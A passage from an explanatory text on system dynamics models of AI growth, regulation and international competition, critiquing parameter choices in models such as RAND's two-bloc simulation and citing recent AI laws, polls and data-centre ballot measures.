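C is the capacity, such as AI capability, and L is the limiter, such as regulation, measured in the same units. The gap between them, C − L, is the part of the capacity that nobody has brought under control. It drives growth at the rate a, and it prompts new limits at the rate k. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

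change in gap per year = (a − k) × gap

If k is larger than a, the gap closes and growth stops. If k is smaller, the gap and the capacity both grow exponentially. If the two are equal, the gap stays constant and the capacity grows by the same amount every year. The table shows the case where a is 0.5 and the gap starts at 1.

| k | Rise in capacity after 5 years | After 10 years | Final rise |
|---|---|---|---|
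| 0.25 | 4.98 | 22.4 | none |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | none |
| 0.75 | 1.43 | 1.84 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

WillPetillo and colleagues report these three patterns and find that which one occurs depends only on the ratio of k to a. The equations give the same result. When growth stops, capacity has risen by the starting gap divided by (k ÷ a − 1). Doubling both rates makes everything happen twice as fast but doesn't change the final level. Other equations could produce the same patterns, so the match doesn't prove that the team's file uses these equations.

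A response strong enough to stop growth may still stop it too late. Suppose capability stands at 0.5 on the team's scale and there are no rules yet, so the gap is also 0.5. If k is twice a, growth stops at 1, which is AGI. If k is 1.5 times a, it stops at 1.5, which is outside the scale.

### Lobbying and eroding rules

In the AI Safety Camp model, growth makes the economy more dependent on AI, which funds lobbying against limits and so allows more growth. Companies can also make voluntary promises that reduce the apparent need for binding rules, or persuade people that "safety" refers only to minor problems. A public scandal can disrupt this growth cycle and both of these tactics.

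The history of recent state laws supports including such a loop. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes it as a pared-back successor to SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed amid industry opposition. SB 53 does not require the third-party audits or the "kill switch" for certain AI systems that, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals would have required.

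New York's RAISE Act, which requires safety plans and incident reports, had a similar history. Its sponsors claim in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that opponents spent millions trying to defeat or weaken it. The sponsors have an interest in making their victory look hard-won, but New York Law Journal (2025) also reports that pressure from technology companies and others led the governor to soften the bill. She agreed to sign it only if legislators amended it, and the amendments reduced the penalties (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, 2026).

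In the small model, lobbying lowers k. WillPetillo and colleagues don't calculate this case, but it is easy to add. If k starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 for each unit rise in capacity, with a at 0.5 and a starting gap of 1 as before, capacity rises by 1.38 before it stops, compared with 1 without lobbying. If k falls by 0.3 per unit, growth never stops. It slows to a sixth of its original pace over about ten years, when an observer would reasonably think that regulation was working, and then speeds up again.

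Rules can also lose force after they pass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an order, signed by President Trump on 11 December 2025, that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. A modeller can represent court defeats, loopholes and weak enforcement as an outflow from L. If L loses 10% a year, k = 1 no longer stops growth. Capacity ends up growing 7.4% a year, because legislators keep replacing the lost rules only if there is a permanent gap to prompt them. In the model, any steady loss, however small, means that k = 1 fails to stop growth. Anyone who hopes to hold AI at a fixed level therefore has to plan to maintain the rules as well as pass them.

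### Adding a delay

The small model lets the limiter respond immediately, although the full model has delays at every step. The following extension is not part of the team's published work. Let D be the gap as the political system perceives and acts on it, which trails the real gap by T years on average:

change in L per year = k × D

change in D per year = (C − L − D) ÷ T

Combining these with the equation for C gives an equation of the same form as that for a weight on a spring. The pull back towards zero is (k − a) ÷ T, and the friction is 1 ÷ T − a. Growth settles down only if both are positive, which requires k to be larger than a, as before, and T to be shorter than 1 ÷ a. When a is 0.5, the delay has to be less than two years.

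The next table keeps a at 0.5, k at 1 and the starting gap at 1, and assumes that the response starts from nothing.

| Average delay (years) | First peak in capacity, above the start | Time to peak (years) | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no peak | – | levels off at 1 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 3.7 | swings fade, and capacity settles at 1 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 4.7 | swings continue at the same size |
| 3 | 3.84 | 5.9 | each swing is almost twice as large as the last |

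With a three-year delay, legislators are still adding rules in response to a gap that has already closed. The rules become much stricter than necessary, and capacity shrinks. Legislators then relax them for too long, and a larger boom follows. A stronger response (a higher k) makes these swings come faster but doesn't stop them, because k has no effect on the friction.

Trained AI models don't lose their abilities when a law passes, so a modeller may want to prevent C from falling. With the three-year delay, growth would then halt, resume when the rules loosened, and halt again. This seems more plausible than capability that swings up and down.

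The two-year limit also depends on how much response times vary. The equations assume that some of the response comes quickly and some very late. If the same average delay is split into two equal, consecutive steps, the limit falls to about 1.5 years. If every response takes the same time, the limit is 1.2 years, and doubling k to 2 shortens it to about 0.7. A law that takes effect on a fixed date resembles this fixed delay, so a strict law that arrives late can be more destabilising than the simple formula implies.

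### How long laws take

The dates of the two state laws give a rough idea of T. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists every vote on the California bill, and BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025) gives the date New York's RAISE Act was introduced. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) confirms when that act takes effect.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 7 January 2025 | 5 March 2025 |
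| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 (most provisions) | 1 January 2027 |
| Total time | just under 12 months | about 22 months |

More than half of the New York delay comes after the signing, and the state used part of that time to build an enforcement system. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports the office's first full-time appointment nine months after the signing. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit two months later.

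Both totals are too short to use as T. They leave out the time between a harm and the bill that responds to it, and the time between a law taking effect and companies changing their practices. They also cover only bills that passed. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* explains that the effort behind SB 53 began with SB 1047 in February 2024. Counting from that date, California's total is about 23 months.

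Whether 23 months is too slow depends on a, which depends on what C measures. If C is the computing power used to train the largest models, which developers have increased four- to fivefold a year, a is about 1.4 to 1.6 and the delay limit is only seven to nine months. If C is instead the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same progress looks much more like a straight line, and the small model's exponential growth would be the wrong starting point.

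The new laws could shorten one part of T. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. WillPetillo and colleagues suggest that seemingly weak transparency laws may matter if they help governments react sooner to future incidents. The RAISE Act's deadline is 12 days shorter, which makes little difference to a two-year legislative process but could help a regulator that already has powers to act. The public may not learn of incidents any sooner, since *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes the safety reports as confidential.

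### How strongly people respond

Polls can help set the starting level of grievance. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, in which 64% considered AI development too fast and 8% too slow. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published eight days earlier, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. A modeller could therefore defend any starting value from 0.53 to 0.86.

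These levels are of little use for estimating k, which describes how fast limits grow as the gap grows. For that, a modeller needs to see how opinion and rules change as AI advances. The Quinnipiac figure for expected harm had barely moved since March, although developers had released considerably better models in that time. This is evidence against a simple link from capability to grievance.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of American adults oppose new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March 2026, while their broader views of AI stayed stable. The survey came out as New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres.

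Voters also acted on this opposition. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure giving residents a say over large tax-funded development districts, which can include data centres. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls it the first ballot measure of its kind. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on 3 November voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests. They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 measures in favour of data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

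The number of contests rose quickly too. Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* projected at least five for all of 2026, and by 11 August Ballotpedia (2026) had counted at least eight certified measures. Some of this increase is due to timing, since campaigners were still qualifying measures for November.

A 40-to-1 result also overstates how uniform opinion is, because measures reach the ballot mostly where a project has already caused a dispute, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. Nine were non-binding. But a poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so opposition there extends beyond the towns that voted.

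Trapnell reports that voters worry about the electricity, water and land that data centres use, and about their noise. The number of buildings therefore drives this grievance, and a modeller should connect the grievance to construction instead of to a capability score. This choice affects forecasts, because if better algorithms let developers improve their models with fewer new buildings, the backlash against construction could weaken while capability kept rising.

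Local votes seem to work quickly but have little effect. A campaign can put a measure on the ballot within months, but a developer that loses in one Ohio town can try another. In a model of the construction pipeline, scattered bans would mostly lengthen the average building time, as a congested grid does. Permit pauses across a state as large as Texas would have a much larger effect while they lasted.

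### Whether the brake will hold

This evidence may mean that backlash slows AI's growth more as AI expands. More construction has brought more local opposition, and the November results give politicians elsewhere a reason to oppose it too. In Labow's survey, majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said that AI is developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. If they mean it, the lobbying loop may be weaker than the AI Safety Camp team assumes.

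But public support may not become political pressure. In the same survey, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, about as many as trusted one party over the other. A voter who wants slower development may therefore have no obvious candidate to support. Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that such rivalry is undermining even a limited slowdown that the few leading developers would agree on and verify.

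A response that would be strong enough within one country can fail because of rivalry between countries. If k is 1 and a is 0.5, but 60% of the activity that the rules prevent moves abroad, k for the world as a whole is only 0.4 and capability keeps growing exponentially. Governments could avoid this by acting together, so a model of regulation needs at least two countries to show whether rules will work despite this rivalry. A single-country model can still show whether the rules would slow that country's own industry.

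An even more immediate problem is that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require plans and reports but don't limit capability or computing power. The fine for repeat violations of the RAISE Act, the New York law, is $3 million, which Anthropic earned in less than half an hour in the third quarter of 2026. These laws may well make AI safer and could lead to stricter ones, but a modeller should not treat their passage as growth in L. So far, the evidence supports setting k well below a for capability, and modelling a much stronger response to data-centre construction in particular places.

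### Sudden incidents

The AI Safety Camp model represents incidents as a steady rate of harm. WillPetillo and colleagues acknowledge that this is artificial, because grievance often jumps after a major event whose timing nobody could have predicted. Averaging makes the equations easier to run, but it can remove the event that would lead to regulation.

Suppose a major incident happens once every five years on average and adds 1 unit of grievance, half of which fades each year. Legislators act only when grievance exceeds 0.8. If the model spreads this harm evenly over time, grievance levels off at 0.29, so the simulation never produces a law. If the model instead simulates separate random incidents, the first one pushes grievance above 0.8 and legislators act. The first incident could happen next month, but there is a 37% chance that none happens in the first five years.

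A Monte Carlo simulation with random incident dates can capture this. It produces a range of dates for the first strict rule, which represents the uncertainty better than a single smooth curve. The average of the runs can mislead, because it may show regulation tightening gradually even though it tightens in one step in every run.

Delays may also shrink after a shock. New York's legislators already had an agreed text for the RAISE Act amendments when they introduced them on 8 January 2026, and the governor signed them 11 weeks later, on 27 March. A legislature with a draft ready when a serious incident occurs might move as fast, so T could depend on how much work politicians and campaigners have already done, including on bills that failed.

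## Choosing parameter values and finding the thresholds

In the small model of capability and regulation, growth stops if k is larger than a and continues if k is smaller, but nobody has measured either number. Modellers have four ways of choosing such parameters: fit them to past data, borrow them from similar technologies, set them according to their own beliefs, or run the model over wide ranges of values and look for results that recur. Most models mix these methods.

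### Four ways of choosing a number

A modeller who fits a parameter adjusts it until the model reproduces past data. Fitting can reveal that the modeller's assumptions are wrong. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which simulates the economies of China and the United States, fits China's AI efficiency to published benchmark results. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If it shrank exponentially, it halved about every five months. But a lead in test scores also shrinks when both models approach the maximum score, and thirteen months of data cannot show whether the trend will last. The simulation also holds American efficiency constant, so the United States can never pull ahead again.

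Fitted parameter values depend on the model's equations as well as the data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when research input doubles. In their basic model, if AI does all AI research, progress accelerates when r is above one, because each improvement adds research capacity that more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding the next.

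*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r. When they measured research input by counting published papers, their central estimates for three fields of AI ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. When they used OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, software efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1 a year and research input at about 1.15, which puts r just below one. The uncertainty is large, and the estimates fall on both sides of one.

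Both calculations leave out the computing power that researchers need to run experiments, which may limit progress. If computing power stays constant while the number of AI researchers grows, a common formula for combining the two cuts every estimate to about a third of its value. All the estimates then fall below one, so the same historical data can put AI on either side of the threshold, depending on the assumption about computing power.

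When AI has too little history to estimate a parameter, a modeller can borrow the value from a similar technology. Smartphones, for example, have gone from a novelty to near-universal use, so a modeller can see their whole adoption curve. It is hard to decide which technology is similar, and in what respect, because AI software can spread as fast as any app, but the data centres that run it take as long to build as other heavy infrastructure.

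Some quantities have neither data nor a precedent. Leaving them out of a model in effect sets them to zero, which is usually the least plausible value, while readers can at least criticise an explicit estimate. The AI Safety Camp team expressed its beliefs on scales from zero to one, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses scenarios. In one scenario, rival blocs put more effort into research but wait longer for its results to feed back, and the time from AGI to superintelligence is 27% shorter than when closed laboratories compete. The difference follows from the assumed effort, delay and exchange of ideas. The paper presents its scenarios as ways to explore assumptions and gives them no probabilities.

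A modeller who runs the model across wide ranges of parameter values doesn't have to defend any single value. If a result holds for almost every combination, uncertainty about the parameters hardly affects it. If it doesn't, the runs show which parameters are worth measuring. Modellers usually sample combinations at random (Monte Carlo simulation), because even ten parameters with ten values each have ten billion combinations.

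### Two blocs and three gaps

Sytsma's RAND model of two competing blocs uses all four methods. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much their economies use it) and hardware (how much they can run). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of zero means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means the leader has a hundred times as much.

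The three equations are:

change in technology gap per year = φ + λx × technology gap + β × usable deployment gap

change in deployment gap per year = ξ + ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − τ × excess deployment

change in hardware gap per year = ψ + μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The three λ terms are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative value means that the follower catches up through imitation and investment. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so the technology gap widens even without the effects of the other variables.

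The remaining terms connect the gaps. Developers learn from deployment at the rate β, and better technology leads to wider deployment at the rate ρ. Hardware limits both effects. Excess deployment is the amount by which the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, and τ sets how strongly this hardware shortage limits deployment. The usable deployment gap is the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, because developers can't learn from AI that has no chips to run on.

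Income pays for hardware at the rate μ. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is the technology gap plus the usable deployment gap. In a slower version of the model, ordinary capital such as factories accumulates over time, so a lead in AI takes longer to become a lead in income.

### Where the ranges come from

The table lists the ranges from which Sytsma draws the parameters.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range | Basis |
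|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Fading or self-reinforcement of the technology gap | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research knowledge; estimates for automated AI research |
| λz | Fading of the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | Smartphone adoption |
| λh | Fading of the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times |
| μ | Effect of income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
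| ρ | Effect of technology on deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ | Strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 | Judgement |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Size of the head start | 0 to 1 each | Judgement |

Some other numbers have a firmer basis. Capital's share of income, which Sytsma fixes at 0.3, comes from decades of national accounts.

Sytsma takes four years as a starting estimate for the half-life of a deployment gap, because smartphone use took that long to rise from 10% to 50%. The sampled half-lives run from about two to eight years. But the smartphone figure measures how quickly people take up a new product, while λz describes how quickly one bloc catches up with another. Two countries can both adopt a technology quickly while the gap between them stays the same.

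For hardware, Sytsma uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres, ranges that include most current projects. These times show how soon a follower could add capacity after deciding to, but not whether it can afford to or how much the leader will build in the meantime.

The lower limit for hardware investment comes from global spending on cloud infrastructure, about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4% of world GDP. The upper limit is a wartime-scale mobilisation, about as large as all spending by American state and local governments.

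Sytsma turns these shares of GDP directly into values of μ, which is questionable. If both blocs spend the same share of their income on hardware, the share cancels out of the gap between them. The savings rate cancels in the same way in Sytsma's own equation for the gap in ordinary capital, where the coefficient is the depreciation rate. By the same reasoning, μ would be the depreciation rate of hardware, which is about 0.2 for chips that last five years. That is twice the upper limit of the range, and leads would then grow in more of the simulations than Sytsma reports.

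Sytsma acknowledges that no evidence exists for either β or ρ, and varies both from 0 to 1 to avoid ruling anything out. This range runs from no effect to a strong one, but it is less neutral than it looks because the effect is already strong in the middle. With β at 0.5, a leader that deploys twice as much AI as its rival would multiply its technology lead by 1.41 every year from learning alone.

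Sytsma also varies AI's productivity relative to a human worker from 1 to 16. The upper value assumes that AI works around the clock, about four times a 40-hour week, and is four times as efficient as a human. This productivity ratio is part of the definition of deployment and doesn't appear separately in the three gap equations, so those equations alone give the same result whatever the ratio is.

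### The upper limit for self-reinforcing technology

The most important number in the model is the upper limit of λx. Software improvements have recently had the same effect as doubling the computing power behind AI every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma cites estimates that automated research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and uses a factor of four. Automated research would then add three times 1.4, or about 4.2 a year, to a leader's growth rate.

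Sytsma counts only part of that gain. Half of software progress matters for the economy, by assumption, and a quarter of the resulting lead survives imitation:

0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. The reduction by a quarter is a belief, chosen for simplicity. The figure of 1.4 already covers software alone, so evidence that software accounts for about half of AI progress is no reason to halve it. That share has some support, since estimates attribute 40 to 60% of improvements in the best AI to algorithms, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also assumes that half of recent progress came from software. Without the halving, the upper limit would be about 1.05.

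Small changes to the other assumptions also have large effects. If a tenth of the lead survives and research is three times as fast, the limit is 0.14. If half of the lead survives and research is six times as fast, it is 1.75.

The model also uses the result incorrectly. The calculation gives the amount by which the log gap widens each year, which is the same regardless of the size of the lead. But in the equation λx multiplies the gap, so a larger lead widens faster. The two numbers are easy to confuse because both have the unit "per year". The table compares them for a leader that starts 28% ahead, ignoring deployment.

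| Years | Technology lead if the log gap widens by 0.5 a year | Technology lead if λx is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 5 | 16-fold | 21-fold |
| 10 | 190-fold | 13 million billion-fold |
| 20 | 28,000-fold | a number with about 2,400 digits |

A positive λx can still make sense, but it needs different evidence. A lead grows by itself only if the bloc with better technology also improves at a faster percentage rate. In Ho and Whitfill's basic model of fully automated research, this happens when r is above one, although the follower's imitation counteracts it. Estimates of r are therefore the best available evidence on whether λx is positive, and they range from below one to above it.

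Chan and colleagues think an r above one is plausible. They find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent acceleration. They conclude that by September 2026 automation had not made research productive enough to start the acceleration, although newer systems were probably getting close. In a simulation that starts today, λx might therefore need to begin below zero and rise above it later.

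### When a lead grows by itself

The loop gain determines whether the leader's advantage fades or grows after the head start ends. Two cases need separate calculations because a hardware shortage changes the loop.

Suppose first that hardware is plentiful and that both λx and λz are negative. Hold the deployment gap at 1. Learning then adds β to the technology gap each year, while imitation removes a fraction of it, and the gap settles at β ÷ (−λx). Each unit of technology gap supports a deployment gap of ρ ÷ (−λz) in the same way. One trip round the loop therefore returns βρ ÷ (λx × λz), and the lead grows if this is above one:

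β × ρ > λx × λz

This is the flywheel condition, named after Sytsma's term for the loop between deployment and learning. It can hold even if rivals copy every technology, provided learning is fast enough.

If hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as it has chips for. The hardware gap then takes the place of the deployment gap, and the loop runs from technology to income to hardware and back to technology. Hardware also raises income directly, which pays for more hardware and slows the fading of the hardware gap from λh to λh + μ. The lead grows if:

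β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

This is the hardware condition. Both conditions assume that each gap would fade on its own. If λx is positive, the technology gap grows even without a loop, and no values in Sytsma's ranges for the other parameters can stop it. The right-hand side of each inequality is then zero or negative.

Sytsma illustrates the model with four archetypes, which are sets of parameter values that represent different views of AI. The table applies both conditions to each archetype, assuming that investment responds quickly.

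| Archetype | β × ρ against λx × λz | If hardware is plentiful | β × μ against λx × (λh + μ) | If hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | lead fades | 0.0005 against 0.060 | lead fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | lead grows | 0.010 against 0.015 | lead fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | lead grows | 0.09 against 0.02 | lead grows |
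| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01 | lead grows | 0.015 against 0.005 | lead grows |

The "stable gap" looks stable only because the leader runs short of hardware. While the leader has spare chips, the loop gain is about 3.6 and the log gap doubles roughly every five years. Once hardware is the limit, the gain drops to 0.67 and the gap fades with a half-life of about 32 years, which is easy to mistake for stability in a 20-year simulation.

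This archetype is also close to the threshold. Raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065, or β from 0.2 to slightly over 0.3, would make the lead grow. Sytsma varied important parameters by 20% in either direction for each archetype and found the same type of outcome in at least 80 of 81 runs. But β's range extends to five times its value in this archetype, so a 20% change covers little of the uncertainty.

The intelligence explosion archetype has a μ of 0.15, which is above the highest value that Sytsma samples, 0.1. The lead would still grow with a μ of 0.1.

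### Four thousand runs

Sytsma's Monte Carlo simulation draws each parameter independently, with every value in its range equally likely. He ran 500 simulations of 20 years each for every combination of four head-start lengths and two investment speeds, 4,000 in all.

About 21% of the runs converged, meaning the leader's advantage eventually faded. In another 28%, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold in income by year 20. The other 51% reached a 100-fold income gap. At that point, a leader that spent 10% of its income on hardware would invest ten times the follower's GDP each year.

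The 28% of runs in the middle show why a growing lead and a large lead need separate counts. Sytsma classifies all of these runs as decisive economic advantage because the gap tends to widen, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. Many real countries differ in income by more than that without one dominating the other.

A longer head start produced more extreme results. With a three-month head start and slow investment, 39% of runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment. The share that converged hardly changed, because the two conditions don't contain the head start. In a linear model such as this one, the starting gap affects how large a lead is at any date, but not whether it grows.

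Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through the hardware loop and only two through the flywheel alone. The flywheel is rarely enough by itself because deployment soon outgrows the available hardware. Runs with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold, and the others took longer.

With 500 runs, chance can move a share of 50% by about four percentage points in either direction. With all 4,000 runs, the margin is about 1.5 points. More runs would reduce this error but would not correct a badly chosen range.

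Drawing every parameter independently can also produce unlikely combinations. If a follower can easily copy the leader's technology, for example, it can probably copy the leader's ways of using it too, so λx and λz should tend to be low together. A modeller who thinks two parameters are related can draw them jointly and compare the results with those from independent draws.

### Acting early or late

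Sytsma also tests two packages of policies that the follower could use in response to a growing lead. The first restricts the leader's access to chips and its ability to expand. The second uses product standards and purchasing rules to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The first is more effective, but with both, acting while the income gap is small generally works better than waiting and acting more forcefully.

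If technology is not self-reinforcing, strong restrictions on chips and expansion usually prevent a 100-fold gap, even when they start after the leader's income has reached five times the follower's. If it is self-reinforcing, restrictions that start late rarely prevent the gap.

The second finding depends heavily on how much the simulated policies change λx. The strongest version lowers it by 0.06. Positive values of λx are spread evenly up to 0.5, so this reduction makes 12% of them negative. The policy prevented a 100-fold gap in the same share of runs with self-reinforcing technology. The medium version makes 8% of the positive values negative and prevented the gap in 6% of these runs. These percentages are close partly by coincidence, because a policy can also delay a 100-fold gap beyond year 20 without reversing the growth. Still, a policy that slowed AI research more would have looked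 much more effective.

### How much the ranges decide

The range for λx is 0.8 wide, and 0.5 of that is above zero. The choice of range alone therefore makes technology self-reinforcing in 62.5% of the draws, and all of those runs diverge.

The ranges also determine the rest of the convergent share. In the remaining 37.5% of draws, the lead fades in the long run if the hardware condition does not hold. Given the ranges for β, μ, λx and λh, the condition fails 53% of the time. Multiplying the two percentages gives 20%, close to the 20.7% average in Sytsma's simulations with fast investment. The share of runs that converge can therefore be calculated from the ranges without running the model.

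The next table repeats this calculation for other upper limits of λx. The limits of 0.14 and 1.75 come from the alternative assumptions about research speed and imitation.

| Upper limit of λx | Draws with self-reinforcing technology | Runs that converge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 53% |
| 0.14 | 32% | 36% |
| 0.5 (RAND) | 62.5% | 20% |
| 1.75 | 85% | 8% |

Sytsma tested different values for capital's share of income, a wider range for depreciation and a threshold lower than 100-fold. None of these changed the results much. But Sytsma reports no test of a different range for λx, the parameter that matters most.

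Climate scientists have had a similar dispute over how much the world would warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Some tried to represent ignorance by treating every value from 0 to 20°C as equally likely. *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2006) points out that this implies a 70% chance of more than 6°C before anyone looks at the evidence. With an upper limit of 10°C, the chance is 40%. Even after researchers took account of the same satellite data, the probability of extreme warming depended strongly on the upper limit. RAND's simulation has no step that uses data to correct the starting range, so its results depend on that range even more.

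Whether a spread is even also depends on how the modeller expresses the parameter. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a cube. Someone who knows nothing about its side length also knows nothing about its volume, but treating every length in a range as equally likely makes some volumes more likely than others.

The same problem affects RAND's deployment gap. Sytsma draws λz evenly between −0.36 and −0.09, which makes the half-life shorter than 3.9 years in two thirds of the runs. If he had drawn the half-life evenly over the same range, only one third would be that short. Both choices seem neutral, but drawing λz evenly makes the follower catch up faster.

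Annan and Hargreaves recommend repeating the analysis with several reasonable starting assumptions. A modeller can also report the results separately for each side of an important threshold. About 2,500 of RAND's runs had a positive λx, and 78% of them reached a 100-fold gap. About 5% of the roughly 1,500 other runs did. These two percentages are more informative than the overall 51%, because readers can combine them using their own estimate of how likely self-reinforcing technology is. A reader who puts it at 10% and accepts RAND's other ranges would get an overall figure of about 13%.

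### Patterns and forecasts

Sytsma would reply to this criticism that the study looks for patterns and doesn't try to forecast, since Sytsma's summary says the results "characterize structural dynamics rather than calibrated forecasts". This is a good answer for several findings. The two conditions don't depend on the sampled ranges. They show that a lead can grow without self-reinforcing technology and that a hardware shortage can protect a leader as well as restrain it. Anyone who later measures β or μ can put the values into the inequalities.

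However, the same summary treats the shares as evidence about the real world, citing the 40 to 60% of runs that reached a 100-fold gap as a sign that such outcomes "do not require exceptional assumptions". The simulations don't support this, because almost all of those runs assume self-reinforcing technology, which Sytsma himself says has no historical precedent. Sampling that assumption 62.5% of the time doesn't make it less exceptional, though it may turn out to be right, and Chan and colleagues give reasons to take it seriously.

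The model also keeps every parameter constant for 20 years. Chan and colleagues list several reasons why self-reinforcement might weaken, including new ideas becoming harder to find, a lack of training data and long training runs that AI cannot easily speed up. Because λx is constant, none of these can take effect partway through a simulation. Imitation also cannot become harder after a technical breakthrough or easier after a leak of the leader's methods.

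The model also leaves out political responses. As the gap widens, the follower's government doesn't become alarmed, look for allies or spend more on AI unless the modeller imposes a policy from outside the model, and voters in the leading bloc never object to the data centres. Each of these responses would form a balancing loop that grows stronger with the gap.

Sytsma notes that if the follower tried harder to catch up as the gap grew, the lead could level off at a very large but finite size. For example, if deployment is left out and λx starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.1 for each unit of log gap, the technology lead stops growing at 7.4-fold. If λx falls by only 0.05 per unit, the lead stops growing at 55-fold. Nobody has measured how strongly countries respond to falling behind in AI, so a modeller who adds this loop has to choose one more range.

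## Testing a model against the record

A model with sensible parameter ranges can still be wrong. Its equations may connect the wrong variables, and a modeller can often find parameter values that hide the mistake. System dynamicists therefore run several tests, each of which can expose a different kind of error.

Forrester and his MIT colleague Peter Senge published the standard list of 17 tests in 1980. Some test a model's equations, others its behaviour, and the rest the policies it supports. In his textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000), John Sterman merged some of these and listed 12. Zagonel and Corbet explain in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* that he dropped the tests of prediction and added a check that the results don't depend on the time step.

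Sterman (1983) argues in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* that tests can only build confidence in a model for a particular purpose, not prove it true. Moosavihaghighi's model of AI investment in the United States is a good example because the paper reports some of these tests and newer data make another possible.

### The US model and its scenarios

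Moosavihaghighi simulates how AI investment affects unemployment and inequality through 11 feedback loops.

| Type | Chain of causes |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing | AI investment raises productivity, which gives firms an advantage over rivals and more profit to invest in AI |
| Reinforcing | Higher productivity leads to automation, which cuts labour costs and frees money for AI |
| Reinforcing | Automation raises unemployment and lowers wages, so owners grow richer and invest more in AI |
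| Reinforcing | AI adoption brings innovation and market dominance, which pay for more AI |
| Reinforcing | Inequality limits access to training, which leaves more people unemployed and widens inequality |
| Reinforcing | Wealth buys political influence, which leads to policies that increase wealth |
| Balancing | Inequality prompts government training programmes, which improve skills and reduce inequality |
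| Balancing | Inequality and unemployment anger the public, which leads to reforms that reduce them |
| Balancing | Unemployment cuts consumer spending, so firms earn less and invest less in AI |
| Balancing | Automation provokes cultural resistance, which slows adoption |
| Balancing | Inequality erodes trust in government, which responds with redistribution |

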